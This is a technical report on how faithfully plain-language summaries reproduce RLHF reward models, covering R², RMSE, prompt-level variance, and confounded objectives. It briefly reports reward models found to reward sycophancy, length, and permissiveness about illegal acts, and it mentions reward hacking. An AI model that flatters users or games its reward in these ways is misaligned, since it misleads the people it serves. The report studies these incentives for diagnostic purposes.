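# Fidelity measures for explanations of reward models

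## What a reward model is and what a faithful summary must reproduce

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. A high score may reflect accuracy, length or flattery, and developers can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers have therefore built methods that describe a reward model as a short list of weighted objectives in plain words, such as "gives concrete steps" or "keeps a friendly tone". They also publish figures for how much of the reward such a list captures, which they calculate using fidelity measures.

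### From comparisons to scores

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and style.

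OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the middle step in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained it to output one number for each prompt and response.

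A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the rankings to the numbers. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the pairs, which pushes each winner's score above the loser's.

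Only differences appear in the formula. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. Then

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

and every predicted probability stays as it was, as does the training loss. So the scores have no natural zero. A score of 3 is neither good nor bad until one knows what other responses to the same prompt get. OpenAI set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that responses written by its contractors averaged 0.

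The unit of a reward score is not well fixed either. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, reports average score gaps between paired responses of 4 to 10 points in one open model, Skywork, and 0.02 to 0.10 in another, ArmoRM. The difference is probably due in part to how ArmoRM was trained. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) multiplied the model's score by a separate scaling variable, which started at 100, before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. An error of 0.05 is therefore trivial for Skywork but serious for ArmoRM, where it is comparable to the average gap between responses.

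The formula can also misdescribe people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses were sampled. Two reward models trained on the same people's preferences can then differ only because those people saw different responses.

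### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The developer can send that response directly to the user or use it as training data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, for instance, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

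In reinforcement learning the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes responses, receives their scores, and shifts its probabilities towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd responses that score high and please nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × (distance of the policy from the starting model).

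The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and β sets how strongly it counts.

A replacement for the reward, or a description of it, must preserve different things for each use. Best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest for each prompt, so doubling all the scores changes nothing. Doubling them matters in reinforcement learning because it doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. The per-prompt constant c(x) affects neither use, since it adds the same amount to the score of every response to x.

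The offset that a reward model adds to all scores for a prompt affects which responses are selected when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep, say, the top 30% as training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order within every prompt. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The largest loss came from a model trained only on pairs. So the offsets in a trained reward model can hold information about quality even though its training objective does not determine them, and a summary meant for filtering data would have to reproduce them.

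### What a summary is

An objective, in the sense that Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the word, is a function that assigns each prompt and response a score for one behaviour described in words. A judge does the scoring: a second language model, which receives the wording, a marking guide and a few examples, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. A summary is a small set of objectives with a rule for combining them,

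r(x, y) ≈ C(s₁(x, y), …, s_k(x, y)),

where each s is the judge's score on one objective and C is the rule. Chen and colleagues tried small neural networks and boosted decision trees for C and found little difference, so they settled on a weighted sum, which is much easier to read. Not every method writes C down. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for a written marking guide, or rubric, under which a judge agrees with the reward model as closely as possible. In its later and better rubrics most explicit weights are gone, and the judge does the combining.

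In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A is a numbered procedure, and response B is a sympathetic paragraph that recommends a dry cleaner.

| Objective | Weight | Judge's score for A | Judge's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives concrete steps | 0.4 | 9 | 3 |
| Keeps a friendly tone | 0.1 | 4 | 9 |
| Warns about risks | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.2 | 3.1 |

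The summary scores A at 5.2 and B at 3.1, a lead of 2.1 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula is an 89% chance that people prefer A. Suppose the reward model itself gives A −3.0 and B −4.5. The summary's scores are about eight points higher, but most of that gap is an offset shared by both scores, which has no meaning here because the formula uses only the difference between them. A's lead in the reward model is 1.5 points, or an 82% chance, so the summary picks the right winner but overstates the margin.

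A summary of this kind rests on two links, and either can break while the other holds.

Among other things, the wording of an objective must match its scores. If the judge gives a 9 to anything with a numbered list, however vague the items, then "gives concrete steps" is the wrong name for what it measures. Chen and colleagues require that an objective's scores differ on average by no more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those an evaluator would give from the wording alone. For routine checking, though, the evaluators were two small language models, one of which also produced the scores being checked, so the check partly compared a model with itself.

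The other link runs from scores to reward. It can fail even if the judge scores all three objectives perfectly. The reward may depend on something absent from the list, such as whether the advice about hot water is correct. Or friendliness may raise the reward only when the user is upset, which a fixed weight of 0.1 cannot express. Chen and colleagues measure this link with the root-mean-square difference between the reward and C's prediction. This calculation doesn't use the wording of the objectives, so relabeling the columns of scores "blue", "green" and "red" would leave the error unchanged.

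### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is how well a summary reproduces its target, the reward it sets out to explain. It is a separate matter whether the target is any good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the name "proxy gap" for the difference between what developers really want, r\*, and the reward they train on, r. With r̂ for the summary's prediction, the whole distance from wishes to summary splits in two:

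r\* − r̂ = (r\* − r) + (r − r̂).

Fidelity measures test how well a summary matches the reward model, not how well it matches human preferences. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT matched the choices of the labellers who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. A perfect summary of these models would make the same mistakes and so reach the same percentages. A summary that predicted the labellers' choices better than the models did would be less faithful, even if it were useful in other ways.

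This is also why a faithful summary can be unpleasant to read. Wang, Xiong and colleagues imagine a reward model that gives a response a high score based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. A faithful summary would have to put length first. A more plausible summary can be less faithful, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. They studied a policy trained on a small open reward model for helpfulness. In the trial they print, their method returned specific practical advice (weight 0.35), length and verbosity (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). A simpler method, which asks a language model for the whole list at once, returned factual accuracy and informative detail (0.59) and coherence (0.16). The simpler method's list sounds like what a helpfulness model should reward, but it omits the permissiveness item, which a safety reviewer would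 most want to see.

Ease of reading is also a separate property. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in a weighted sum. A reader can inspect every term, but hardly anyone could keep 89 weights in mind and predict a score from them.

A summary can aim to reproduce either a reward model or the human labels it learned from. The labels are harder to match, so accuracy on one target is a poor guide to accuracy on the other. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward modelling to language models, labellers who understood the task in much the same way still disagreed a good deal. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs. If we treat the contractors as interchangeable, that rate implies that no predictor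 could match single labels more than about 84% of the time. Predictions of a reward model's outputs have no such ceiling, because the model gives the same input the same score each time. Consistent with this, ARGO's rubrics trained on a reward model's outputs reached about 76% accuracy on examples kept out of the search, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the raw labels. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model's smoothing of noisy judgements.

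All the summaries so far are global, meaning that each gives one list for the reward model's behaviour over a whole range of prompts. A local explanation covers a single comparison, for example that response A beat response B because of its steps. Jiang and colleagues (2025), as described by Chen and colleagues, produce local explanations by rewriting a response along fixed attributes such as helpfulness or verbosity and checking whether the reward model's preference changes. A local explanation can be right where the global summary is wrong, since the weight given to each criterion may change with the prompt. ArmoRM is designed to work this way. A small added network sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Sodhi and colleagues concede that ARGO's single rubric per domain can be too coarse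 where sales reports and legal documents need different standards.

### Why people want summaries, and how they test them

The most common reason is to find incentives that nobody intended, like the permissiveness above. Another is to compare reward models, which differ more than their similar training suggests. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer, and some models gave very low scores to words for particular groups of people. Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO to compare two groups of raters. The reward model trained on ordinary users favoured concrete deliverables even if they had minor inaccuracies, while the one trained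 on experts put more weight on accuracy and following instructions.

The most ambitious use of a summary is editing it to change the trained model's behavior. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). When they changed that weight, the resulting models deferred much less to users' stated opinions. However, their weighted sum was itself the training reward, so the summary and its target were the same. For a rubric distilled from an existing reward model, Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliably an edit carries over to the trained policy.

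Researchers have several ways to test whether a summary is good enough for such purposes. Many fit a regression from the objectives' scores to the reward and report explained variance, the share of the reward's variation that the prediction accounts for. Others count how often the summary and the target give the higher score to the same response in a pair. Some build a reward out of known objectives and check whether a method recovers them, or edit one behaviour in a response and check whether the reward changes as the summary predicts. Researchers have also studied theoretically how far a policy can go wrong when its reward is slightly inaccurate. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on their summaries, scored the results with the original reward, and on that basis claim to capture more than 90% of reward behaviour. Some researchers also ask people to score responses from the wording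 of the objectives and check whether their scores match the judge's.

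## Explained variance of reward scores

The most direct way to test a summary is to use it to predict the rewards of many responses and measure the errors. Researchers report the result in three main ways, and the same summary can look perfect on one and useless on another.

### Three measures of fit

Write rᵢ for the reward of response i, r̂ᵢ for the summary's prediction, and r̄ for the average reward in the sample. Explained variance is

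R² = 1 − Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)².

The numerator is the sum of the summary's squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always predicting the average reward. R² is therefore 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as the average, and negative for less accurate ones.

The squared correlation is less strict than R² because it measures only how closely predictions and rewards follow a straight line, whichever line that is. Suppose the rewards average zero and a summary predicts exactly twice each reward. The points all lie on a line, so the squared correlation is 1. But each error is as large as the reward, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and R² is 0. A summary that predicts the negative of each reward ranks the responses in reverse order and has an R² of −3, but its squared correlation is also 1.

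The squared correlation between predicted and actual reward scores is the R² that the predictions would reach after the best linear rescaling, so it is always at least as high as their R². An ordinary linear regression already chooses the best scale and offset for the data used to fit it, so the two measures are equal on that data, but they can differ on held-out data. Rescaling with a positive slope doesn't change which response best-of-n selection picks, but the scale of the scores matters in reinforcement learning.

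The third measure, root-mean-square error (RMSE), is the typical size of an error in the reward's own units:

RMSE = √( Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / n ).

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a summary has an RMSE of 0.1. That sounds like 90% accuracy. But if the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, predicting the average every time does just as well, and R² is 0. The two measures are connected by

R² = 1 − (RMSE / standard deviation of the rewards)².

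With a typical error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the reward scores, R² would be 0.89. Even an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 0.32 standard deviations, which may well exceed the difference in score between two decent answers to the same question.

### How Obj-Disco builds a summary from its errors

Chen and colleagues use RMSE both to build a summary and to test it. Their method, Obj-Disco, adapts matching pursuit, a signal-processing technique that approximates a complicated signal by adding one simple component at a time. It requires the reward and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, for example at steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500. The responses of successive checkpoints to one prompt form a trajectory that shows what training changed.

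Each round of the search goes as follows.

1. The program draws 100 prompts at random. For each one it computes the squared difference between the true reward and the current summary's prediction, averaged over the checkpoints, and it keeps the 25 prompts with the largest averages. These are the prompts where the summary explains least.
2. A proposer model reads their trajectories three at a time, together with the objectives already found. For each batch it names two behaviours that seem to change during training, in at most ten words each. In most experiments the proposer is GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge.
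3. The judge scores the responses on every candidate. The program adds each candidate to the summary in turn and refits the weights on all checkpoints except the last. Weights cannot be negative, since a behaviour that training discourages can be reworded as its opposite.
4. The program selects the candidate that gives the smallest error on the last checkpoint.
5. The selected candidate must pass two checks. One is the comparison of wording and scores described earlier. The other requires the policy's average score on the objective to follow a simple curve over training, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off.

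The search drops any candidate that fails either check, and that round adds nothing to the summary. The search stops when the summary has as many objectives as the user asked for. The weights Chen and colleagues report come from a final fit on 100 random prompts.

The curve check is probably easy to pass. It allows a mean squared error of 0.12, which means a typical error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the permitted curves also have three adjustable parameters but are fitted to only four or five checkpoints.

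The error that guides the search is called Obj-Error:

Obj-Error = √( (1/T) Σₜ E[ (r(x, y) − C(s₁(x, y), …, s_k(x, y)))² ] ).

Here T is the number of checkpoints, and E averages over prompts and checkpoint t's responses to them. Obj-Error is an RMSE, so converting it to a share of variance explained requires knowing how much the reward varies over the same responses. The 90% that Chen and colleagues advertise comes from their retraining test, Model-Fit, not from Obj-Error.

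They suggest adding objectives until the improvement in Obj-Error becomes small. Because Obj-Error involves a square root, even a modest-looking drop from 0.10 to 0.07 removes about half of the unexplained variance.

The held-out checkpoint is a weaker test than it sounds, partly because the search has already used it to choose the objectives. It also seems to contain only one response per prompt, since a trajectory has one response from each checkpoint. The error measured there can therefore show whether the summary predicts which prompts lead to high rewards, but not whether it would correctly rank two answers to the same prompt.

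### Variance between prompts and within them

The total variance of a set of rewards splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompts' average rewards + average variance among responses to the same prompt.

In an invented example, an easy prompt and a hard prompt have two responses each. The average reward scores for the two prompts are 3 and −3, so the variance between prompts is 9. Each response's score is 1 point from its prompt's average, so the variance within prompts is 1.

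| Response | Reward | Summary P | Summary Q | Summary W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better answer | 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Easy prompt, worse answer | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | −1 |
| Hard prompt, better answer | −2 | −3 | −3.1 | 1 |
| Hard prompt, worse answer | −4 | −3 | −2.9 | −1 |
| R² | | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Picks the better answer | | by chance | never | always |

Summary P has an R² of 0.9, but it predicts only the prompt averages, so it can only choose between answers at random. Summary Q scores the wrong answer higher both times and still has an R² of 0.88. Summary W is the only one of the three suitable for best-of-n, yet its R² is 0.1.

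A summary can easily end up like P. Answers to legal questions will score high on an objective such as "explains legal risks", and answers to most other questions will score low, however good the answers are. If the reward model also scores legal answers high, the objective gets a large weight and a good R² even though it doesn't distinguish one legal answer from another. Like the per-prompt offsets discussed earlier, this part of the fit matters for filtering pooled responses but not for best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

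If there are several responses per prompt, the remedy is to subtract each prompt's average from the rewards and from the predictions, then compute R² on what remains. P now gets 0, Q gets −0.21 and W gets 1.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. Its experiment compares a judge with reference labels, whereas a fidelity test would compare a summary with a reward model, but the arithmetic is the same. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and four ordinary responses to each prompt. Three responses came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100.

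The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses and 0.27 within prompts. The squared correlations were 0.22 and 0.07. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so most of the apparent agreement was about which prompts had good answers.

Landesberg then let the judge choose one response per prompt and calculated recovery:

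recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices).

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge identified the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Part of the trouble was coarse scoring. The judge used only about 20 different numbers, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare the two responses directly in 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. So the judge could often tell responses apart even when its scores didn't show the difference. Summaries may have the same weakness, since their judges also give whole numbers, although a weighted sum of several scores will tie less often.

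Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, all had lower correlations within prompts than overall.

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

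The overall correlation happens to rank the judges in this small group correctly, so it has some value, but it overstates how good they all are. It can also rise without any useful improvement. When Landesberg recalibrated the judges' scores with a curve that never reverses their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery did not change.

Landesberg also estimated that best-of-4 selection needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 for 25% recovery, 0.42 for 50% and 0.76 for 75%. These estimates are rough, as the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21%, less than they imply.

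The four responses in the main test came from different models or instructions. Developers who use best-of-n usually draw all the responses from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. A pilot that did this had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. It covered only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is in the expected direction.

### How the sample changes the figure

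Because R² divides the errors by the variance of the rewards, choosing more varied responses can raise it. If a summary's errors have a variance of 1 and the rewards for a set of good answers have a variance of 2, R² is 0.5. Adding terrible answers, whose low rewards the summary predicts with errors of the same size, could increase the variance of the rewards to 10. R² would then be 0.9, even though the predictions are no more accurate.

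Landesberg used real responses to measure the effect of adding a bad one for each prompt. This fifth response came from a model told to be unhelpful, and the main analysis excluded it. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its square from 0.22 to 0.67. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs with an unhelpful response, excluding ties, but its accuracy on pairs of ordinary responses stayed at 67.6%. Subtracting prompt averages would not have prevented the rise in correlation, because the bad responses widen the spread within each prompt. Recovery also rose, from 21% to 67%, so even a measure based on decisions depends on which responses are available to choose from.

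Other statistics that divide by the variance of a sample behave the same way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge got 4.72% of the items wrong. Zhu then held that error rate fixed in a simulation and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a standard measure of a test's consistency, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, it was 0.52 both for the judge's marks and for marks with no errors. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the sample next to any such ratio. For R², this means reporting the standard deviation of the rewards, so that a reader can calculate the RMSE and judge whether errors of that size matter.

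A narrow sample causes the opposite problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines judged benchmarks and finds that when it compares only ten frontier models, differences between the models account for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in judges' scores on three of four question sets. A summary could miss every difference between those models' average scores and still have an R² of 0.95.

These effects matter for Obj-Disco because its checkpoints include the policy before training. R² over all checkpoints would probably be higher than R² over the last one alone, because early responses tend to be worse and easier to recognise. A sensible sample contains the kind of responses the summary will be used on. For best-of-n, that means several responses per prompt from the model that will generate them in use.

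### Do judges follow their own criteria?

R² can also test a judge that weighs the criteria itself, like the ones that apply ARGO's rubrics. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. For each question, the judge used a five-point scale to compare a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict.

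The paper regresses the verdict on the five criterion scores, first alone and then with their squares and products added, and calls the higher R² "schematic adherence". In this report's terms, the verdict is the target and the judge's own criteria are the objectives.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest explained variance, 0.74, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 0.55. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had 0.48 when it reasoned before answering and about 0.40 when it didn't. DeepSeek-R1-32B had 0.29 with reasoning and between 0.10 and 0.13 without. The squares and products added only 0.02 to 0.04, so a slightly more complicated formula would not explain the weak judges' scores much better.

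Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they are given. This is plausible for the judges with the lowest R², but a judge can follow its instructions and still have an R² below 1. The instructions also told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would weigh style differently for code and for poetry, and a regression with one set of weights would leave that variation unexplained. The benchmark also records answers it cannot parse as "no preference", which adds noise.

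The benchmark ranks models with an Elo-style method that combines the verdicts on all the questions. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on these combined scores, R² rose to 0.998. They regard this as a false appearance of certainty. Averaging also explains the increase, because combining hundreds of verdicts per model removes most of the variation between questions and leaves the differences between models, just as averaging by prompt leaves the differences between prompts. The criteria may therefore explain the ranking almost perfectly even if they explain few of the individual verdicts.

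A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), replaces R² with √(1 − R²), the typical error in standard deviations. The best judge above has an error of 0.51 and the worst 0.95, so the best looks a good deal less faithful than it does when described as "74% explained".

### Explaining an essay-scoring model

Automated essay scorers, used in school testing, are a close parallel to reward models because they also turn a text into a number. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six scorers, one for each combination of three essay prompts and two traits, Expression and Conventions, with about 12,700 student essays per prompt. They then tried to reproduce the scorers' outputs from 61 measurable features of the text, such as clause length, vocabulary and word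 overlap between neighbouring sentences.

They compared four kinds of summary and give the range of R² over the six scorers.

| Summary | R² | Essays used for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of six feature groups chosen from theory | 0.33–0.57 | same as for fitting |
| Averages of clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | same as for fitting |
| Up to eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | same as for fitting |
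| Random forest on all the features | 0.81–0.95 | held-out 20% |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, did best for every scorer even though its test was harder. Since each scorer handled a single prompt, none of its R² comes from differences between prompts, which makes 0.81 to 0.95 more impressive than the same figures on a mixed set of chatbot questions. But essays by thousands of schoolchildren probably vary much more in quality than several answers from one chatbot, which would make a high R² easier to reach.

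Hemenway and Wolfe keep this fidelity separate from the scorers' agreement with human markers, which they measure with quadratic weighted kappa (between 0.78 and 0.89). They also insist on checking fidelity before interpreting any feature. If they had picked the six theoretical groups because these are easy to read, they would have explained a summary that misses about half of the variation or more.

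The forest fits better, but it produces a summary that nobody can read directly. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The forest can represent thresholds and interactions, but it also uses all 61 features separately, while the other three methods compress them first. A plain weighted sum of all 61 features would have helped to separate these explanations, but it was not among the four methods tested.

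The researchers calculated how much each feature moved the forests' predictions. The top feature for all six scorers was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. This held even for Conventions, the trait meant to cover grammar and mechanics. Features that the researchers had matched to the Conventions marking guide accounted for only 12% to 18% of the combined importance of that trait's top 15 features. The scorers may have rewarded long, connected essays when they were meant to grade grammar. Or the grammar features, which were simple rules for things like repeated punctuation, may have been too crude to capture what the scorers had learned.

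## How a close fit can name the wrong objectives

A summary can have a high R², meaning that its predictions are close to the rewards, even if the reward doesn't depend on the objectives it lists. A different list of objectives might have given the same predictions.

### Objectives that rise and fall together

Suppose a reward model rewards detail and nothing else. Detailed answers are usually long, so detail and length have a correlation of 0.95 in the sample. If we measure everything in standard deviations from its average, the best prediction of the reward from length is 0.95 times the length, and

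R² = 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

If a reward model rewards detail and ignores length, but the longer responses are also the more detailed ones, a summary that lists only length could explain 90% of the variance in reward. Testing the summary on new responses from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, because the longer responses would still be more detailed. Padding a response with empty sentences would expose it, because the summary would predict a higher reward but the actual reward wouldn't change.

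Listing both objectives solves this if both scores are exact, because a regression then gives detail all the weight. But while a program can count words exactly, a judge's score for detail will contain errors. If that score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.32, the best-fitting weights become 0.49 for detail and 0.48 for length, with an R² of 0.95. A reader would wrongly conclude that length counts for as much as detail, when length only improves the predictions by correcting for errors in the detail score.

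Weights on correlated objectives also vary more from sample to sample. If two objectives have a correlation of ρ, the standard errors of their weights are 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large as they would be without the correlation. When ρ is 0.95, this factor is about three.

An objective's weight is the change in predicted reward for one extra unit of its score, so even a well-estimated weight doesn't by itself show how much the objective matters. An objective with a weight of 0.35 can matter less than one with a weight of 0.08 if the first objective's scores hardly vary. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of that objective's scores makes the weights comparable, but it doesn't separate the effects of objectives whose scores rise and fall together.

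### What psychologists learned from modelling experts

Psychologists ran into the same problem when they used weighted sums to describe how experts reach judgements, such as a clinician's diagnosis from a set of test scores. Some chose between rival models by checking which one's predictions correlated better with the expert's judgements. Birnbaum's *The Devil Rides Again* (1973) used invented, error-free data to show that the wrong model can have the higher correlation.

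In his first example, a clinician rates patients' neuroticism from two tests, one scored from 1 to 8 and the other from 1 to 3. The ratings follow this rule exactly:

rating = 30 + (first score − 6) × (4 − second score).

A weighted sum of the two scores has a correlation of 0.930 with the ratings (R² = 0.86). The multiplicative model that researchers used at the time has a correlation of only 0.899, even though the ratings are multiplicative, because it assumes that zero on each test is a true zero.

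The weighted sum gives the second test a positive weight because, on average, an extra point on that test raises the rating by 1.5. But the highest ratings go to patients who score 7 or 8 on the first test, and for them a higher second score lowers the rating. If a reward model worked like this, a weighted sum summarizing it would give an objective the wrong sign among the high-reward responses that best-of-n has to choose between.

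Birnbaum's second example shows the opposite mistake. The ratings are additive, but the scores are unevenly spaced (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), and each step up adds one point to the rating. The additive model now has a correlation of 0.933 and the multiplicative model 0.998. Judges' scores could cause the same problem, since going from 3 to 4 on an objective may not represent the same difference as going from 8 to 9.

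Norman Anderson's approach was to vary the inputs independently and plot the results. If the rule is additive, the curves for different values of the second input run parallel, and an overall correlation can hide the fact that they don't. In *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, Anderson (1977) also insists on proper tests of fit for simple algebraic models.

If a model's form is hard to identify from its fit, so are its weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared fitted weights with random and equal ones. For each of several prediction problems, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had drawn 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs. They had also tried giving every standardised input the same weight. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

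| Outcome | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the last problem, experimenters assigned each ellipse a value using the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product, yet a plain sum of the three inputs has a correlation of 0.97 with the result. Rubrics for language models may contain similar dependencies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes criteria that should count only if a response has met another criterion, and warns that a flat weighted sum gives credit for them even when it hasn't.

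Dawes explains the success of equal weights by a "flat maximum", meaning that small changes to the best weights hardly change the predictions. In his example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have correlation ρ, the correlation between the two sums is (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ), which rises to 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. When two objectives are this highly correlated, a summary that gives the first twice the weight of the second could make almost the same predictions as one that does the reverse.

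Fitted weights can still be useful. They clearly did better than equal weights on the psychiatric diagnoses, where the researchers had data on 861 patients. The study of grades had only 90 students and ten inputs. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 observations per input to beat equal ones, and Obj-Disco's final fit, with 100 prompts and usually two or three objectives, easily meets that. Reward scores also contain none of the luck that affects a student's grades. But his threshold is for prediction, and a summary can meet it with weights that are a poor guide to priorities. Psychologists called such a model a "paramorphic representation", because it reproduces an expert's judgements without describing how the expert reaches them.

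### Length as the usual suspect

Length is the most familiar confounder in reward modelling. Singhal and colleagues investigated its role in RLHF in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which Chen and colleagues cite for the finding that training can make responses too long. Length is also a likely confounder in Hemenway and Wolfe's essay scorers, where the top feature included the number of sentences and so may partly have stood in for length.

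More recent measurements cover the labels people use to train or test reward models and judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that use only the surface form of two responses, such as length and formatting. Across five public datasets, these predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Guessing between two responses would get 50%. A summary of such labels needs to score well above 67% before its accuracy is good evidence for the objectives it names.

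Controlling for length can also go wrong. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, was designed so that the preferred responses would be no longer than the rejected ones. As a result, always picking the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs, so length still predicts the labels, but in the opposite direction.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* also cites an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements that found almost no bias towards long answers. The two findings are compatible because length can predict labels when better answers happen to be longer, even if making an answer longer would not change anyone's verdict. A regression can't distinguish this from a case where length itself affects the verdict. The surface predictors also use more than length and predict labels rather than reward scores, so their accuracy doesn't show what R² a word count would reach on a reward model.

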